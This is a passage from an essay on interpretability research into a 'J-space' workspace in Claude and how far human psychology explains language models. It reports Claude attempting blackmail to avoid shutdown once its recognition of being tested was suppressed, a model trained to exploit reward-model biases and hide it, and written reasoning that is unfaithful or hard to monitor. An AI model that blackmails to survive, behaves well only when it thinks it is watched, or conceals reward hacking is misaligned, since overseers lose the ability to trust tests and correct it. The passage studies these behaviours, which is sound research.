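Psychology is a useful guide only to the extent that models resemble people. They might do so because they learn from human writing, or because similar problems can have similar solutions, as when birds and bats separately evolved wings. Gurnee and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a model that has to reason in several steps benefits from storing a result once in a form that many of its parts can use. Claude developed such a workspace without anyone designing it, before its developers trained it to behave as an assistant.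 But its earlier training also used human writing, so either explanation could account for this. Finding a workspace in a model trained on something other than human language, such as protein sequences, would be better evidence for the second.

Some similarities between people and AI models have simpler explanations. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to ignore a concept while copying a text, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they had not mentioned it. A simpler explanation is that the instruction mentioned the concept, since they also found that a mention alone could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

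The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that this is a general problem, because experiments on language models are hard to control and what Anthropic earlier called introspection may be something else. It also calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That may be a good objection to claims about consciousness, but the swaps tested predictions that could have failed, and many of those involving numbers did. The essay adds that a company can benefit from making its AI seem conscious, because this attracts employees and makes customers feel attached to the AI. Anthropic studied its own models and chose the commentators, so it is important for outsiders to repeat the work, as Nanda has begun to do.

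Models also differ clearly from people. People can usually keep only three or four things in mind, and these fade within seconds. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six at a time, but a language model can also look back at its internal representations of earlier text. A psychologist would therefore be wrong to assume that a model had forgotten whatever was no longer in its workspace. Even Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices, could recall far more digits than a person can. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and that its connections do not change as a result of a conversation.

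The resemblance is therefore partial, and people have to test it separately for each ability. A theory of human memory may help them decide what to test in a model but predict the results poorly.

### Reading human motives into a machine

The lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so even a very inhuman process would show up as a list of human words. In one test, Claude read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down that day. The lens showed "threat", "survival" and "death". A model would also need these concepts to follow the plot of a thriller, so their appearance does not show that Claude was afraid of dying. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model represented an emotion in the same way whether it belonged to the user, another character or the AI itself. The word "panic" in the lens therefore does not identify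 who is panicking, or show that anyone is.

Changing the contents of the J-space can show what a representation does without settling whether the model feels anything. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude read the emails. Normally, Claude wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never tried to blackmail the executive in 180 runs. After the researchers removed such words from the J-space, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe.

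Researchers can also check their interpretations on a model that was deliberately given a motive. Gurnee and colleagues examined one that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score AI answers, and to hide this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a model without this training, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model.

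A reading with no worrying words does not prove that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, just as Claude could continue a Spanish passage without it. The lens might also miss a plan whose main idea has no one-word name. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the model relates these ideas.

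### Why the resemblance might fade

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to follow what they are doing and can reveal steps that would otherwise be hidden. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it didn't.

But written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite a study in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. People also make up explanations for their own behaviour, so psychologists are used to checking what people say against what they do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

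Models may become harder to understand in human terms as they improve. Training that rewards only correct results does not encourage a model to reason as people do. A system that made discoveries beyond human knowledge might also need concepts that people have no words for. New designs could change the workspace too. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace, which a list of words would describe poorly.

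Researchers could check whether this is happening by repeating the same experiments on each new generation of models. It would be a warning sign if swaps worked less often, if more of the lens's readings made no sense, or if investigators failed to find the kinds of planted motives they had found before. The swaps worked better in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, so there is no sign yet that larger models are harder to read in this way, though three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

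If the swaps began to fail, the problem might be in the lens rather than the model. Researchers could check with a sparse autoencoder, a program that finds recurring patterns in a model's numbers without using its vocabulary. If altering those patterns still changed the model's answers in consistent ways, the model would still have a workspace, but human words would no longer describe its contents. Researchers would then have to work out what each pattern means from its effects, with little help from psychology.
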